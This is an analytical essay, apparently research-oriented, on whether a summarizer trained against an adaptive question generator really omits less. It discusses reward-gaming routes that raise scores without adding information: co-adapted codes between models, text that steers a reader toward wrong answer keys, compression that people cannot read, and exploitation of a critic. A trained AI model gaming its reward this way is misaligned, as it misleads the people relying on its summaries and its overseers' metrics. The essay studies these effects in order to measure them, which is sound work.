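# Testing whether a summarizer trained against an adaptive question generator really omits less

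## How a summarizer is trained against a question generator

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to turn a long text into a shorter one that keeps the important content. Language models summarize reports, meetings and books for people, and software agents summarize their own history into a short working memory.

A summary can mislead by stating something false or by leaving something out, and the second fault is harder to catch. A checker can compare a false sentence with the source, but an omission leaves no sentence to compare, and someone who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it. An omission here means information that the source contains and a user needs, but that the summary lacks. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from models that write compressed memories for other models. As the space for the memory shrank, the writing model kept the eye-catching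 details and an outdated conclusion but dropped the dull rule that governed the case. The share of trials in which a second model could recover the right value fell from 0.46 to zero. The second model always abstained when given an empty memory, but it repeated a wrong value in up to 39% of trials when given the lossy one.

One way to reduce omissions is to train the summarizer against a second model, the questioner, which writes questions about the source and is rewarded when the summary doesn't contain the answers. The summarizer's score on those questions usually rises during training, but this doesn't guarantee that its summaries include more of what people need, as a small example shows.

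### One training step

Take this invented notice as the source:

> The clinic's vaccine refrigerator failed on the night of 3 March and reached 14 degrees. Staff moved the stock to a backup unit at 7 a.m. The flu vaccine is still usable, but staff must discard the measles vaccine. Nurses must log the backup unit's temperature twice a day until an engineer repairs the refrigerator on 12 March.

The summarizer writes several drafts. Here are two, each thirty words long.

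- Draft A: "The clinic's vaccine refrigerator failed on the night of 3 March and reached 14 degrees. Staff moved the stock to a backup unit. A repair is due on 12 March."
- Draft B: "The clinic's vaccine refrigerator failed on the night of 3 March. Staff must discard the measles vaccine. Nurses must log the backup unit's temperature twice a day until 12 March."

The questioner reads the source and writes questions with an answer key. A reader, which may be a third model or a person, then tries to answer the questions from each draft alone.

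| Question | Answer key | From draft A | From draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On what night did the refrigerator fail? | 3 March | right | right |
| Which vaccine must staff discard? | measles | no answer | right |
| How often must nurses log the temperature? | twice a day | no answer | right |
| At what time did staff move the stock? | 7 a.m. | no answer | no answer |
| What did the refrigerator cost? | 900 euros | not valid | not valid |

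The last question has no answer in the source, so a validity check removes it before scoring. Coverage is the share of a stated set of source-answerable questions that a reader can answer correctly from the summary. On the remaining four questions, draft A's coverage is one in four and draft B's is three in four. These scores depend on which questions are in the set. Without the question about 7 a.m., the same draft B would have full coverage. Whether the missing time is also an omission depends on the user. Someone working out how long the vaccines stayed warm needs it, but a nurse on the next shift doesn't.

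The trainer then updates both models. Suppose it subtracts 0.005 points per word, or 0.15 for thirty words. Draft A ends up with 0.10 and draft B with 0.60. Their mean is 0.35, so the trainer adjusts the summarizer's weights to make drafts like B more likely and drafts like A less likely. The same answers determine the questioner's reward, which for each question is the fraction of drafts that failed it. The measles question earns 0.5, the date question 0, and the 7 a.m. question 1. This pushes the questioner most strongly towards the 7 a.m. question, which is about the fact that the fewest readers of this notice would want.

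### The two objectives

Write $x$ for the source, $s$ for the summary, and $(q,a)$ for a question with its key. Let $v(q,a,x)$ be 1 if the question is valid, meaning that it is clear and the source supports the key, and 0 otherwise. Let $c(q,a,s)$ be 1 if the reader's answer from the summary matches the key, and 0 otherwise. The summarizer's training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,c(q,a,s)\mid v(q,a,x)=1\,\right]-\lambda\,|s|$$

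and the questioner's training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,v(q,a,x)\,\bigl(1-c(q,a,s)\bigr)\,\right].$$

The first is expected answer accuracy on valid questions, minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each word of the summary. The second is how often the questioner produces a valid question that the reader gets wrong.

Without the length penalty, the summarizer could score well by copying out the source. In a milder form of this problem, *SCOPE* (2026), a system in which one model sets document-based tasks and another solves them, produced longer and longer answers when nothing limited length, because the model that graded them tended to score long ones higher. Some designs set a hard cap on length, and others include length in the reward. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) takes the second approach for written summaries of an interaction history, combining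 the summary's length with the accuracy of a second model that predicts responses from it.

The factor $v$ keeps the questioner from earning reward for invalid questions. Without it, the questioner could profit from asking things the source document doesn't answer, such as the price of the refrigerator. When *SCOPE* was run without its validity checks, the task-setting model drifted into generic tasks unrelated to the source document. Such a check may have to remove most of the questions. Search Self-Play, a method for training agents that answer questions by running searches, rewards its question writer with one minus the solver's average success rate, on verified questions only, which is essentially the questioner's objective above. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran that method and found that only 8.3%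 of the questions from early training passed verification.

### Why the questions should move

A simpler approach, which can work well, is to fix the questions before training starts. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a summarizer that reads a scientific paper in pieces and rewrites a running summary of at most 500 tokens (word fragments). Each paper came with five multiple-choice questions, which a frozen reader answered from the final summary. The reader gained a point for a right answer, got nothing for "insufficient information", and lost a third of a point for a wrong guess. On 338 new papers, with questions produced the same way, the untrained model scored 31.30. Training with the question reward alone raised the score to 54.44, and adding step-by-step rewards for informativeness and for sticking to the text raised it to 66.39.

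One comparison run used only the step-by-step rewards. Its summaries contained an average of 63.4 source-supported claims, against 54.0 for the full method under the same cap, but it still scored only 50.30. Including more facts evidently does not ensure coverage of the ones a given set of questions calls for.

A summarizer trained against a fixed list of questions cannot memorize answers for documents it hasn't seen, but it can learn what kinds of things the list covers and omit everything else. Training also relies on comparing the scores of different drafts, so once every draft answers the whole list, the scores tie and provide no training signal. An adaptive question generator, which keeps changing during training, should help with both problems. When the summarizer starts to include dosages and dates, the generator is no longer rewarded for asking about them, and its training pushes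 it towards whatever the drafts still omit. Ideally, the summarizer cannot ignore any part of the source for long without lowering its score.

The argument assumes that the questioner ranges over the things people care about. Nothing in its objective makes it do so.

### From human abstracts to self-play

The first question-based rewards relied on people's judgement of what was important. Arumae and Liu (2018), in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, trained a system that builds a summary by selecting words from a news article. The articles came with highlights by human editors, which provided a fixed list of questions based on what the editors thought mattered. Arumae and Liu turned each sentence of the highlights into a fill-in-the-blank question by deleting a name or the sentence's main word, as in "The first vials of an ____ vaccine should land in Liberia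 Friday." The reward was the average log-probability of the right answers given the summary, plus a term for word pairs in common with the highlights, minus penalties for choppy selections and for straying from a target length.

Arumae and Liu's system improved modestly on earlier ones. It scored 11.6 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one, while the best earlier system in their comparison scored 10.9. Raising the number of questions per article from one to five lowered the validation score slightly, from 11.2 to 10.8. They suspected that their texts were too short for extra questions to matter, since the system read only the first hundred words of an article and kept about forty.

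A year later, *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019) used up to 400 words and ten questions per article, and added a test with human readers. Crowdworkers filled in blanks taken from the human highlights of 80 test articles, divided among four kinds of summary. They got 62.3% right with the question-trained summaries, 53.7% with summaries from a version without question training, and 87.3% with the human highlights themselves.

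This is the nearest thing in the early work to a test of coverage with people, but it is weaker than it looks. The workers saw the extracted summary as bold text in the full article, so they could read the rest of the article too. The version without questions also lacked the rest of the reinforcement learning, so the 8.6-point difference is not due to the questions alone. The test blanks were made the same way as the training blanks, and some of the blanks were easy to guess. When the deleted word was the main word of the sentence, a model given no text got 34.9% right, and adding an extracted summary raised that only to 36.3%.

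Human highlights are scarce, so they eventually run out as a source of new questions. With self-play, a model writes its own questions instead. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model in three roles. As questioner, it gets a few documents from a cluster and writes a question with a reference answer. As responder, it gets the whole cluster, including documents the questioner didn't get, and attempts the question eight times. As verifier, it votes eight times on whether each attempt matches the reference answer. The questioner also gets its most recent solvable questions, with an instruction to write harder ones. SPELL trains the model to answer questions about long documents that it has in full, not to summarize them, and it imposes no word limit.

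Its questioner's reward follows a bell curve that peaks when the responder succeeds half the time. A question the responder gets right in four of eight attempts earns 1, one it gets right once earns about 0.08, and one it never gets right earns zero. Search Self-Play's rule would give the last two 0.875 and 1. Yang and colleagues reason that a model learns most from questions at the edge of its ability, and that success rates near zero often indicate a wrong reference answer. Someone training a summarizer has a similar reason to distrust questions that every draft fails. The 7 a.m. question lowered both drafts' scores by the same amount, so it could not help tell the better draft from the worse, yet under the plain objective it gave the questioner the highest reward.

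SPELL provides the most direct evidence that adaptive questions train a model better than fixed ones. On four groups of long-document benchmarks, the full method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 38.2 to 47.2. When Yang and colleagues froze the questioner, the model reached 42.6, so adapting the questions accounts for about half of the gain. An outside model confirmed that the questions got harder over training only when the questioner kept learning. Self-play's advantage over a static question set, which a stronger model had written over the same documents, varied with the model being trained. A weak base model scored about the same with either method (40.8 with the static set, 40.6 with self-play), while the strongest model they tried gained 2.0 points from self-play and nothing from the static set. In mathematics and coding, *INFUSER* (2026) likewise found that an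 8-billion-parameter question generator that learned alongside the solver beat a frozen one four times its size. However, its generator is rewarded for questions that improve the solver on a development set, rather than for questions that stump it.

There is decent evidence that models learn question answering better from a question generator that adapts during training. I would not assume the same holds for summarization without a test, because trivial questions could do more harm there. A question-answering model that practises on a trivial question loses a little training time, but a summarizer with a thirty-word limit that learns to mention a detail like 7 a.m. has to leave something else out.

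*SUMONE* (2026) trains a summarizer without questions. It hides parts of an agent's past record, has a frozen model restore them from the summary and the retained context, and rewards the summarizer for how well the model does so, with a penalty for length. This removes the question generator's blind spots, but what counts as important then depends on which passages the procedure hides.

### SummQ, the closest published system

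*Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, describes SummQ, a system that puts a summarizer and a question writer into one loop. SummQ consists of prompted language models, by default copies of GPT-4o. Summary generators draft a summary, and quiz generators write ten multiple-choice, ten true-or-false and ten short-answer questions about the document. Reviewers criticize the summary and the quiz, and an examinee takes the quiz using only the summary. The generators then revise their work based on the criticism and the questions the examinee missed. The loop runs for at most three rounds and stops early if no complaints remain.

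In the larger configuration, three agents fill each role. They draft separately, an aggregator merges the drafts, a ranker picks the best individual draft, and the agents vote between the merged draft and the ranker's pick. A reviewer's complaint stands if a second reviewer made it too. Otherwise, the reviewers debate it for one round and vote.

SummQ does all of this at run time. It updates no weights and starts over with each document, so it can show what quiz feedback does for one summary but not whether a model learns to omit less. The quiz is also not an adversary in the sense of the objectives above, because the quiz writers are not rewarded when the summary fails. Their prompts ask for questions on key points, spread over the whole document, with 30% easy, 50% medium and 20% hard.

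The quiz seems to help. Wang and colleagues removed the quiz generators, quiz reviewers and examinee, then measured ROUGE-1, the single-word overlap with a human-written summary, on a collection of film scripts.

| Version | ROUGE-1 with quiz | ROUGE-1 without quiz |
|---|---|---|
| One agent per role | 39.30 | 34.30 |
| Three agents per role | 41.58 | 39.49 |

GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 25.78 on the same scripts. With single agents, drafting and review without the quiz accounted for 8.5 of the 13.5 points gained over that prompt. With three agents per role, the quiz added only about two points, which suggests that extra reviewers find many of the same problems. The comparison reports overlap scores but not summary lengths, so some of the difference could come from longer text. ROUGE-1 rose from 38.14 after one round to 41.58 after three, then stayed there through five. The full system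 cost $14.45 per script, compared with $0.18 for the simple prompt.

The examinee's accuracy on the quiz also rose from round to round, but this does not by itself show that the summaries omitted less. SummQ sends the missed questions to the quiz generators as well as to the summary generators, with an instruction to avoid "trivial or overly detailed content". Accuracy can therefore rise either because the summary gains the missing fact or because the quiz drops the question.

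People judged SummQ too. Five PhD students compared summaries of 20 recent papers in language processing, with the source at hand, and picked the better of two for informativeness, coherence and factual accuracy. They preferred SummQ's to GPT-4o's in 88% of comparisons and to those of o3, another OpenAI model, in 82%. They also remarked that SummQ's summaries were much longer, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten them and ran the comparison again. The win rates fell to 65% and 60%. (Their text prints the shortened version's name beside both pairs of figures. The higher pair must belong to the full-length summaries, since the lower one is introduced as the result after shortening.)

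Most of SummQ's apparent advantage disappeared when its summaries were shortened from an average of 2,084 words to 1,573. The shortened summaries were still longer than those from o3, which averaged 1,450 words, and GPT-4o, which averaged 982. They won 65% of the time against GPT-4o, but they were 60% longer. The comparison with o3 is fairer because the lengths differ by only about 8%, and a modest preference for SummQ remains there.

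The students said which summary they preferred, but nobody checked what a reader could learn from it, so their preferences don't establish coverage. None of SummQ's tests had people write their own questions, hidden from the system, for the summaries to answer. For any summarizer trained against a question generator, the claim to test is that its summaries answer people's questions more often than equally long and equally accurate summaries from the same model without that training.

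## Why scores from the training question generator overstate coverage

The summarizer's training score is an average over the questions the generator writes, but people would ask a different mix. Training helps most with the kinds of question the generator asks most often, so the summarizer's score on the generator's questions tends to rise faster than its score on people's questions.

### The question mix

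Sort the source-answerable questions into types. For each type $t$, let $g_t$ be its share of the questioner's questions and $h_t$ its share of people's questions. Take summaries of the same documents, at the same length, from the summarizer before and after training, and have the same reader answer from both. Let $D_t$ be the change in accuracy on type $t$. Then

$$\underbrace{\sum_t g_t D_t}_{\text{own-family gain}}-\underbrace{\sum_t h_t D_t}_{\text{human-question gain}}=\sum_t (g_t-h_t)\,D_t .$$

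The own-family gain is the rise in coverage on questions from the training question generator or a closely related model. The human-question gain is the rise in coverage on questions that were never used in training and were written by people who saw neither the summaries nor the generator's output. The overstatement is the own-family gain minus the human-question gain.

Here is an example with invented numbers and four types of question. The last three columns are in percentage points.

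| Type | $g$ | $h$ | $D$ | $g \times D$ | $h \times D$ | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | 0.60 | 0.25 | +0.20 | 12.0 | 5.0 | +7.0 |
| Reasons | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.08 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Caveats | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Implications | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 13.8 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The summarizer gains 13.8 points on questions from the training generator's own family but only 6.6 on human questions. The transfer ratio, which is the second gain divided by the first, is 0.48, so slightly less than half of the apparent improvement carries over to human questions. Nearly all of the overstatement comes from names and numbers, which the generator's questions cover more than twice as often as human questions do. The 13.8-point gain also doesn't show that coverage of caveats did not improve at all.

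Both sets of shares add up to one, so adding the same amount to every $D_t$ leaves the overstatement unchanged. The overstatement is zero if training helps every question type equally or if the two question mixes match. It can also be negative. If the summarizer had improved by 20 points on caveats and not at all on names and numbers, the human-question gain would still be 6.6 points, but the own-family gain would be only 3.8.

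The overstatement is likely to be positive because $g$ helps determine $D$. A type that makes up 60% of the training questions supplies most of the training signal, so the summarizer learns to keep the content needed to answer that type. In one version of their reward, Arumae and Liu took every answer from four classes of names (people, places, organizations and miscellaneous). Questions with a reason or a caveat as the answer therefore had a share of zero, and the summarizer received no direct reward for keeping such content.

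Jeong and colleagues found that a narrow training score hid large differences between summarizers. Besides their work on scientific papers, they trained summarizers to keep notes on a user during a long chat, with a reward based on how accurate the notes were at the end. Three training methods earned similar rewards of 8.79, 8.98 and 9.00 out of 10. An assistant then used the notes in 500 new conversations, and GPT-4.1 rated how satisfied the user would be. Compared with having no notes, the notes that had scored 8.79 and 8.98 lowered satisfaction by 0.30 and 0.28 points, while those that had scored 9.00 raised it by 0.05. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to false and missing details in the middle of conversations, which can derail the assistant's replies but do not count in a rating of the final notes. In the notation above, that content had a $g$ of zero. Because a model also produced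 the satisfaction ratings, the result shows a gap between two automatic measures and does not establish one between a model's ratings and people's.

The identity depends on two conditions that are easy to break in practice. The first is that both summarizers are scored on the same questions. A raw training curve breaks this condition because the questions change as the questioner learns. The second is that $D_t$ is the same whoever wrote the question, which is doubtful when question types are coarse. For example, under "names and numbers", a questioner might ask for clock times while people ask for doses, and the summarizer might have improved only on clock times.

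### What a length limit does

In the example, accuracy on implications fell by four points. Training can cause this even when the summarizer improves overall, because using more words on one type of content leaves fewer for the others.

Suppose that doubling the words spent on any type always adds the same number of points of accuracy on that type. One more word then raises the training score by an amount proportional to $g_t/w_t$, where $g_t$ is the questioner's share for the type and $w_t$ is the number of words already spent on it. At the best split, moving a word between types gains nothing, so $g_t/w_t$ is equal across types and the words are divided in proportion to the questioner's shares. A 100-word summary would have 60 words on names and numbers, 25 on reasons, 10 on caveats and 5 on implications. Dividing the words by people's shares would instead give 25, 30, 25 and 20. If the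 untrained summarizer had split its words evenly, training would cut the words on implications from 25 to 5.

This produces summaries like Draft A of the refrigerator notice, which gives the temperature but omits the measles vaccine.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent that improves a score based on only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. A resource limit forces trade-offs among all these attributes. They prove that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum. This is because, as long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the agent can lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on one that the score includes, and get a higher score.

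"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but reward only revenue and engagement. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. Something similar could happen to a summarizer. Early training could help all readers, and later training could shift words away from content the questioner ignores. But the paper's theorem is about attributes that get no weight, and a questioner that asks about implications 5% of the time still gives the summarizer some reason to mention them.

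Training can also make summaries denser, which eases the pressure from the length limit. Under the same cap of 500 tokens, Jeong and colleagues' untrained model averaged 33.0 source-supported claims per paper, and their fully trained one averaged 54.0. A gain that large could improve scores on every type of question at once. Their trained summarizer scored 34.26 with a cap of 100 tokens, 66.39 with 500 and 67.04 with 800, so for their questions, space was scarce at 100 tokens but hardly scarce beyond 500. Losses on neglected question types are most likely with tight caps, and late in training, when the easy gains in density are gone.

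Teaching a summarizer to be brief does not teach it what to keep. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a model to summarize unfinished reasoning so that a second model can continue it. The trained summarizer's improvement came from a reward that made it weigh necessary information against the word budget, and keeping to the budget alone did not produce it. When a question generator supplies the reward, the information that counts as necessary is whatever the generator asks about.

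### Familiar wording and wrong answer keys

Even if the questioner asked about each type as often as people do, its score could still be too high, and one reason is wording. Draft B reads "Nurses must log the backup unit's temperature twice a day", and the questioner asks, "How often must nurses log the temperature?", which repeats the draft almost word for word. A nurse starting a shift might ask, "Do I need to check anything tonight?" The same fact answers that question, but the reader has to work out that logging a temperature counts as checking something. A summarizer trained for long against one questioner can learn to use the phrases that questioner uses most, which makes the facts easier for the reader to find when that questioner asks than when someone else does.

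Wrong answer keys also inflate the scores. Suppose the questioner misreads the notice, asks "Until what date is the flu vaccine usable?", and gives "12 March" as the answer key. That is the repair date, and the notice gives no expiry date for the vaccine. If the reader makes the same mistake, its answer matches the key and counts as coverage. Training then rewards the summarizer more for drafts that put the flu vaccine next to 12 March, which makes the reader more likely to make the mistake.

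Models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 points after adjusting for other features such as accuracy. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across companies. A reader or validity checker from another vendor is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

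Voting among models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. These questions tested what the models knew. Answer keys should be wrong less often when the models can read the document, but the remaining errors are probably ones that several models would share.

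Wrong answer keys can also lower the score. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers served as the key for marking others, the marking was too generous to models less accurate than that one and too harsh on more accurate models, which got no credit for being right where the key was wrong. If either error stayed constant, it would shift coverage equally before and after training and wouldn't affect the measured gain. It distorts the gain only if training changes how often it occurs, as it does when the summarizer learns to write text that leads the reader to give answers matching wrong keys.

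### When models take their own tests

Two studies measured how much a model benefits from taking a test that it wrote itself. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, start from relative performance, which is a model's accuracy on a test divided by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on that test. This corrects for tests that are simply easier. A model's self-bias is then

$$B(M)=R(M\mid \text{test written by }M)-R(M\mid \text{test written by people}),$$

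where $R$ is relative performance. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60% on a test, 0.103 would be worth about six percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately. For wrong labels, they had each model supply the answer keys to human-written questions. For question domain, they had someone else reword and answer the questions the model chose. For language style, they had the model reword human-written questions and kept the human answer keys.

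| Cause | Mathematics: bias | Share | Language understanding: bias | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Language style | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |

The shares are percentages of the sum of the three causes. That sum is larger than the total self-bias on both tasks (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so the causes overlap and the percentages are only a rough guide. OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators, who would have been too expensive. The figures for question domain may include some of o3-mini's own tendencies and mistakes.

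They also tried to remove the bias. In one set of mathematics tests that started with a self-bias of 0.121, letting each model correct its keys after seeing other models' answers lowered the bias only to 0.111. The correction had little effect because it raised the accuracy of the keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini. Adding fixes for domain and style lowered the bias to 0.100, and then pooling questions from several models lowered it to 0.022. Different models' biases partly cancel, which is one argument for scoring a summarizer with question generators that were not used to train it.

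I expect the question mix to matter more for a summarizer, and wrong answer keys less, than in *SILENCER*, where these shares suggest the mix was minor next to wrong keys. Yuan and colleagues' models wrote questions for a set task with a set description, and no model trained against its own questions. A question generator with a long document has much more freedom in what to ask about, and the summarizer's training then widens the differences in accuracy between question types. Wrong keys should matter less because the answers are in the document, where a checker can look for them.

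Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, distinguished the bias that comes from writing a test from the bias that comes from marking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, and all three translated them into English. Xu and colleagues then subtracted each model's average rank on the other two models' tests from its average rank on its own. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means a model's own test favours it.

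| Who marked the translations | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent scoring program | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| The model that wrote the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

The biases from writing a test and from marking it add up. When the model that wrote the test also marked it, favouritism increased for all three models, by 0.055 ranks for GPT and 0.457 for Claude. The same risk arises in a training loop when one model, or several versions of it, writes the questions, checks their validity and marks the answers.

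These figures come from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages in which the models write poorly and repeat themselves. With English chat prompts, the bias was near zero for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005), though not for GPT (−0.205). For all three models, the bias from writing the test was smaller when the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts were chosen instead of the 50 most repetitive. A questioner that writes varied English should therefore give its own family less of an advantage than one that reuses a few templates. The bias was measured against other models' rankings, not people's judgements, so any preferences that all three models share would not show up.

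Marking bias may also be milder for summaries than for other text. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) had nine models rate one another's work and compared the ratings with those of trained human annotators. When human ratings were equal, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own output higher than that of other models. GPT and Claude models also favoured others from their own family, but Llama and Mistral models did not. Most of the models favoured their own work less on summaries than on open-ended questions. Checking a short answer against a key also leaves less room for preference than rating a whole text.

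Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both tested models on tests those models had generated. Neither group trained a summarizer against a questioner, so applying their results to such a summarizer is an inference. They also measured how high a model scores, not how much it improves. An untrained summarizer from the questioner's family may already benefit from familiar wording, and if training leaves that benefit unchanged, it doesn't affect the measured gain. But training may increase the benefit, because the summarizer earns its reward on those same questions.

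### Models that adapt to one another

The summarizer, questioner and reader can also adapt to one another in ways that raise the score without adding information. Suppose the summarizer learns to end each summary with a bare date, and the reader learns that this is always the repair date. That reader would answer "When is the repair?" correctly every time, but a new reader would see "12 March" and not know what happens on that date.

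Research on Lewis signalling games offers a way to separate this effect from a real gain in information. In these games, a speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener tries to reconstruct the object from the message alone. The two start without a shared language and have to develop one. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed that their joint loss splits into two parts:

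$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{H(X\mid M)}_{\text{information loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\rho^{*}(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid m)\bigr)}_{\text{co-adaptation loss}}.$$

Here $X$ is the object and $M$ is the message. The information loss is the uncertainty about the object that would remain even for an ideal listener. The co-adaptation loss is the distance between the actual listener's guesses, $\rho$, and the ideal listener's, $\rho^{*}$. If the object is the facts in the source and the message is the summary, the score can rise because the summary omits less, which lowers the information loss, or because this reader has become better at reading this summarizer, which lowers the co-adaptation loss without reducing omissions.

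To estimate the two parts, Rita and colleagues froze the speaker and trained a new listener from scratch until it read the messages as well as possible. The new listener's remaining errors estimate the information loss, and any extra errors by the original listener estimate the co-adaptation loss. (A later section does something similar with fresh questioners.)

Rita and colleagues' main experiment used objects with six attributes of ten possible values each, which makes a million objects, and trained on 4,000 of them. The information loss soon fell to nearly zero on both training and new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The speaker and listener got more than 99% right in training, but a new listener that learned the language from the training objects got only 58% of the attributes right on new objects. They then restarted the listener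 after every update of the speaker and stopped its training each time before it could overfit. With a speaker trained this way, a new listener got 95% right.

Adaptation can help a speaker by training it to make itself understood. When Rita and colleagues removed the co-adaptation loss from the speaker's training, performance on new objects fell by about 15 points. The damage comes from fitting one overtrained listener too closely. Summarizers start from ordinary language rather than meaningless symbols, so they have less need to invent a code, and the size of the effect in the game is no guide to its size in summarization.

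Freezing the reader, as Jeong and colleagues did, stops it from adapting to the summarizer, but the summarizer can still learn the reader's quirks. In Rita and colleagues' equations, the listener (here, the reader) learns only from the co-adaptation loss, while the speaker (the summarizer) learns from both parts of the loss.

Jeong and colleagues derive a closely related split for summaries. They use a critic, a model that predicts the right answers from the summary, to give the summarizer feedback at each step. For a summary $z$, the full history $H$ and the answers $Y$, the critic's average loss is

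$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(Y\mid z)\bigr]=I(Y;H\mid z)+H(Y\mid H)+\Delta.$$

The first term on the right is the relevant information that the summary has lost. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even with the whole history, which no summary can reduce. The third, $\Delta$, is the mismatch between the critic's predictions and the best possible predictions from the summary. A summarizer can lower the critic's loss by preserving more information, or by writing in a way that this critic happens to interpret well.

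In Jeong and colleagues' test on scientific papers, keeping the critic's feedback throughout training gave a score of 57.10. Fading it out around the middle of training, so that only the question reward remained, gave 66.39. They explain the difference by late training exploiting the critic's mismatch, and the result is consistent with that. But fading the feedback out earlier or later gave about 61, so timing mattered as well. Even constant feedback did slightly better than the question reward alone.

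A summary can also be clear to models and obscure to people without joint training. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted models to compress texts for another model and to ignore human readability. The compressed texts mixed languages, symbols and emoji. On ten long passages with three questions each, university students did worse with the compressed text than with the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high. The test is small, but it compares model and human comprehension directly, which matters for summaries that people will read.

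However, a model from another family could also understand the compressed texts. On a larger set of questions, Kimi got 68.7% right from text it had compressed itself, and Gemini got 77.1% right from the same text. So among models that have not trained together, a difference between model and human readers seems more likely than a special understanding within a model family, though joint training could change that.

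### Whether an adversary's score is too low

There is a good argument that scores from the training question generator should understate coverage. Training pushes the generator to ask about whatever the summaries omit, and ordinary readers don't look for omissions so persistently. A summarizer that does reasonably well on the generator's hardest questions should do better on the average reader's questions.

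The argument is correct in the ideal case, where the question generator is a perfect adversary. Suppose the trained summarizer's accuracy is 70% on names and numbers, 50% on reasons, 35% on caveats and 25% on implications. If each type is weighted by its share of people's questions in the earlier example, coverage is 46%. A perfect adversary would ask only about implications, so the summarizer would score 25%. Accuracy on the worst type can't exceed an average over all the types, so this score is a lower bound on coverage for any mix of types.

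The measured gain can also be too low. A questioner that has adapted to the trained summarizer mostly asks questions that the summarizer still gets wrong, such as the 7 a.m. question that both drafts failed. In the identity, this questioner gives a high $g$ to types with a low $D$, so the overstatement becomes negative.

But this protection covers only the questions that the questioner can and does ask. If it could write valid questions only about names, numbers and reasons, the lowest accuracy it could find would be 50%. True coverage is 46%, so 50% would be too high to serve as a floor.

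Even a questioner that can write every type of question may have no incentive to do so, because invalid questions receive no reward. Questions about names and numbers are easy to validate because the source states the answer. Questions about implications usually require inference, so a checker may reject many of them. The example below combines invented validity rates with the accuracies above.

| Type | Share of questions that are valid | Reader's error rate | Expected reward |
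|---|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| Reasons | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Caveats | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.260 |
| Implications | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.225 |

The questioner gets the most reward for asking about names and numbers, the type on which the summarizer is already best. Switching to caveats increases its reward only once the reader's accuracy on names and numbers passes about 73%. If training continued until all four types gave the same reward, 0.15 per question, the reader's accuracy would be 84% on names and numbers, 70% on reasons, 62% on caveats and 50% on implications. Training would have put pressure on every type, but the most omissions would remain in implications, the type for which valid questions are hardest to write.

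In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who keeps revising the score as conditions change can end up better off, even when a fixed score would eventually do harm. This gives some support for training against an adaptive question generator. But that person knows everything that matters and can see what the agent has neglected. A question generator learns only from its reward, so it has no way to detect a neglected type of information that never brings it reward.

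The same limit applies to any worst-case score. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) has a model answer questions from compressed text, both directly and after rebuilding the original passage. It keeps the lower of the two scores, because a text can serve one use and lose details that the other needs. That score still wouldn't detect failure in a third use, such as a person skimming the text for a warning.

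Some questioners aren't worst-case adversaries. SPELL's bell-curve reward, for example, wouldn't reward a questioner for continuing to ask about a fact that every draft leaves out.

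## Checking the questions asked during training

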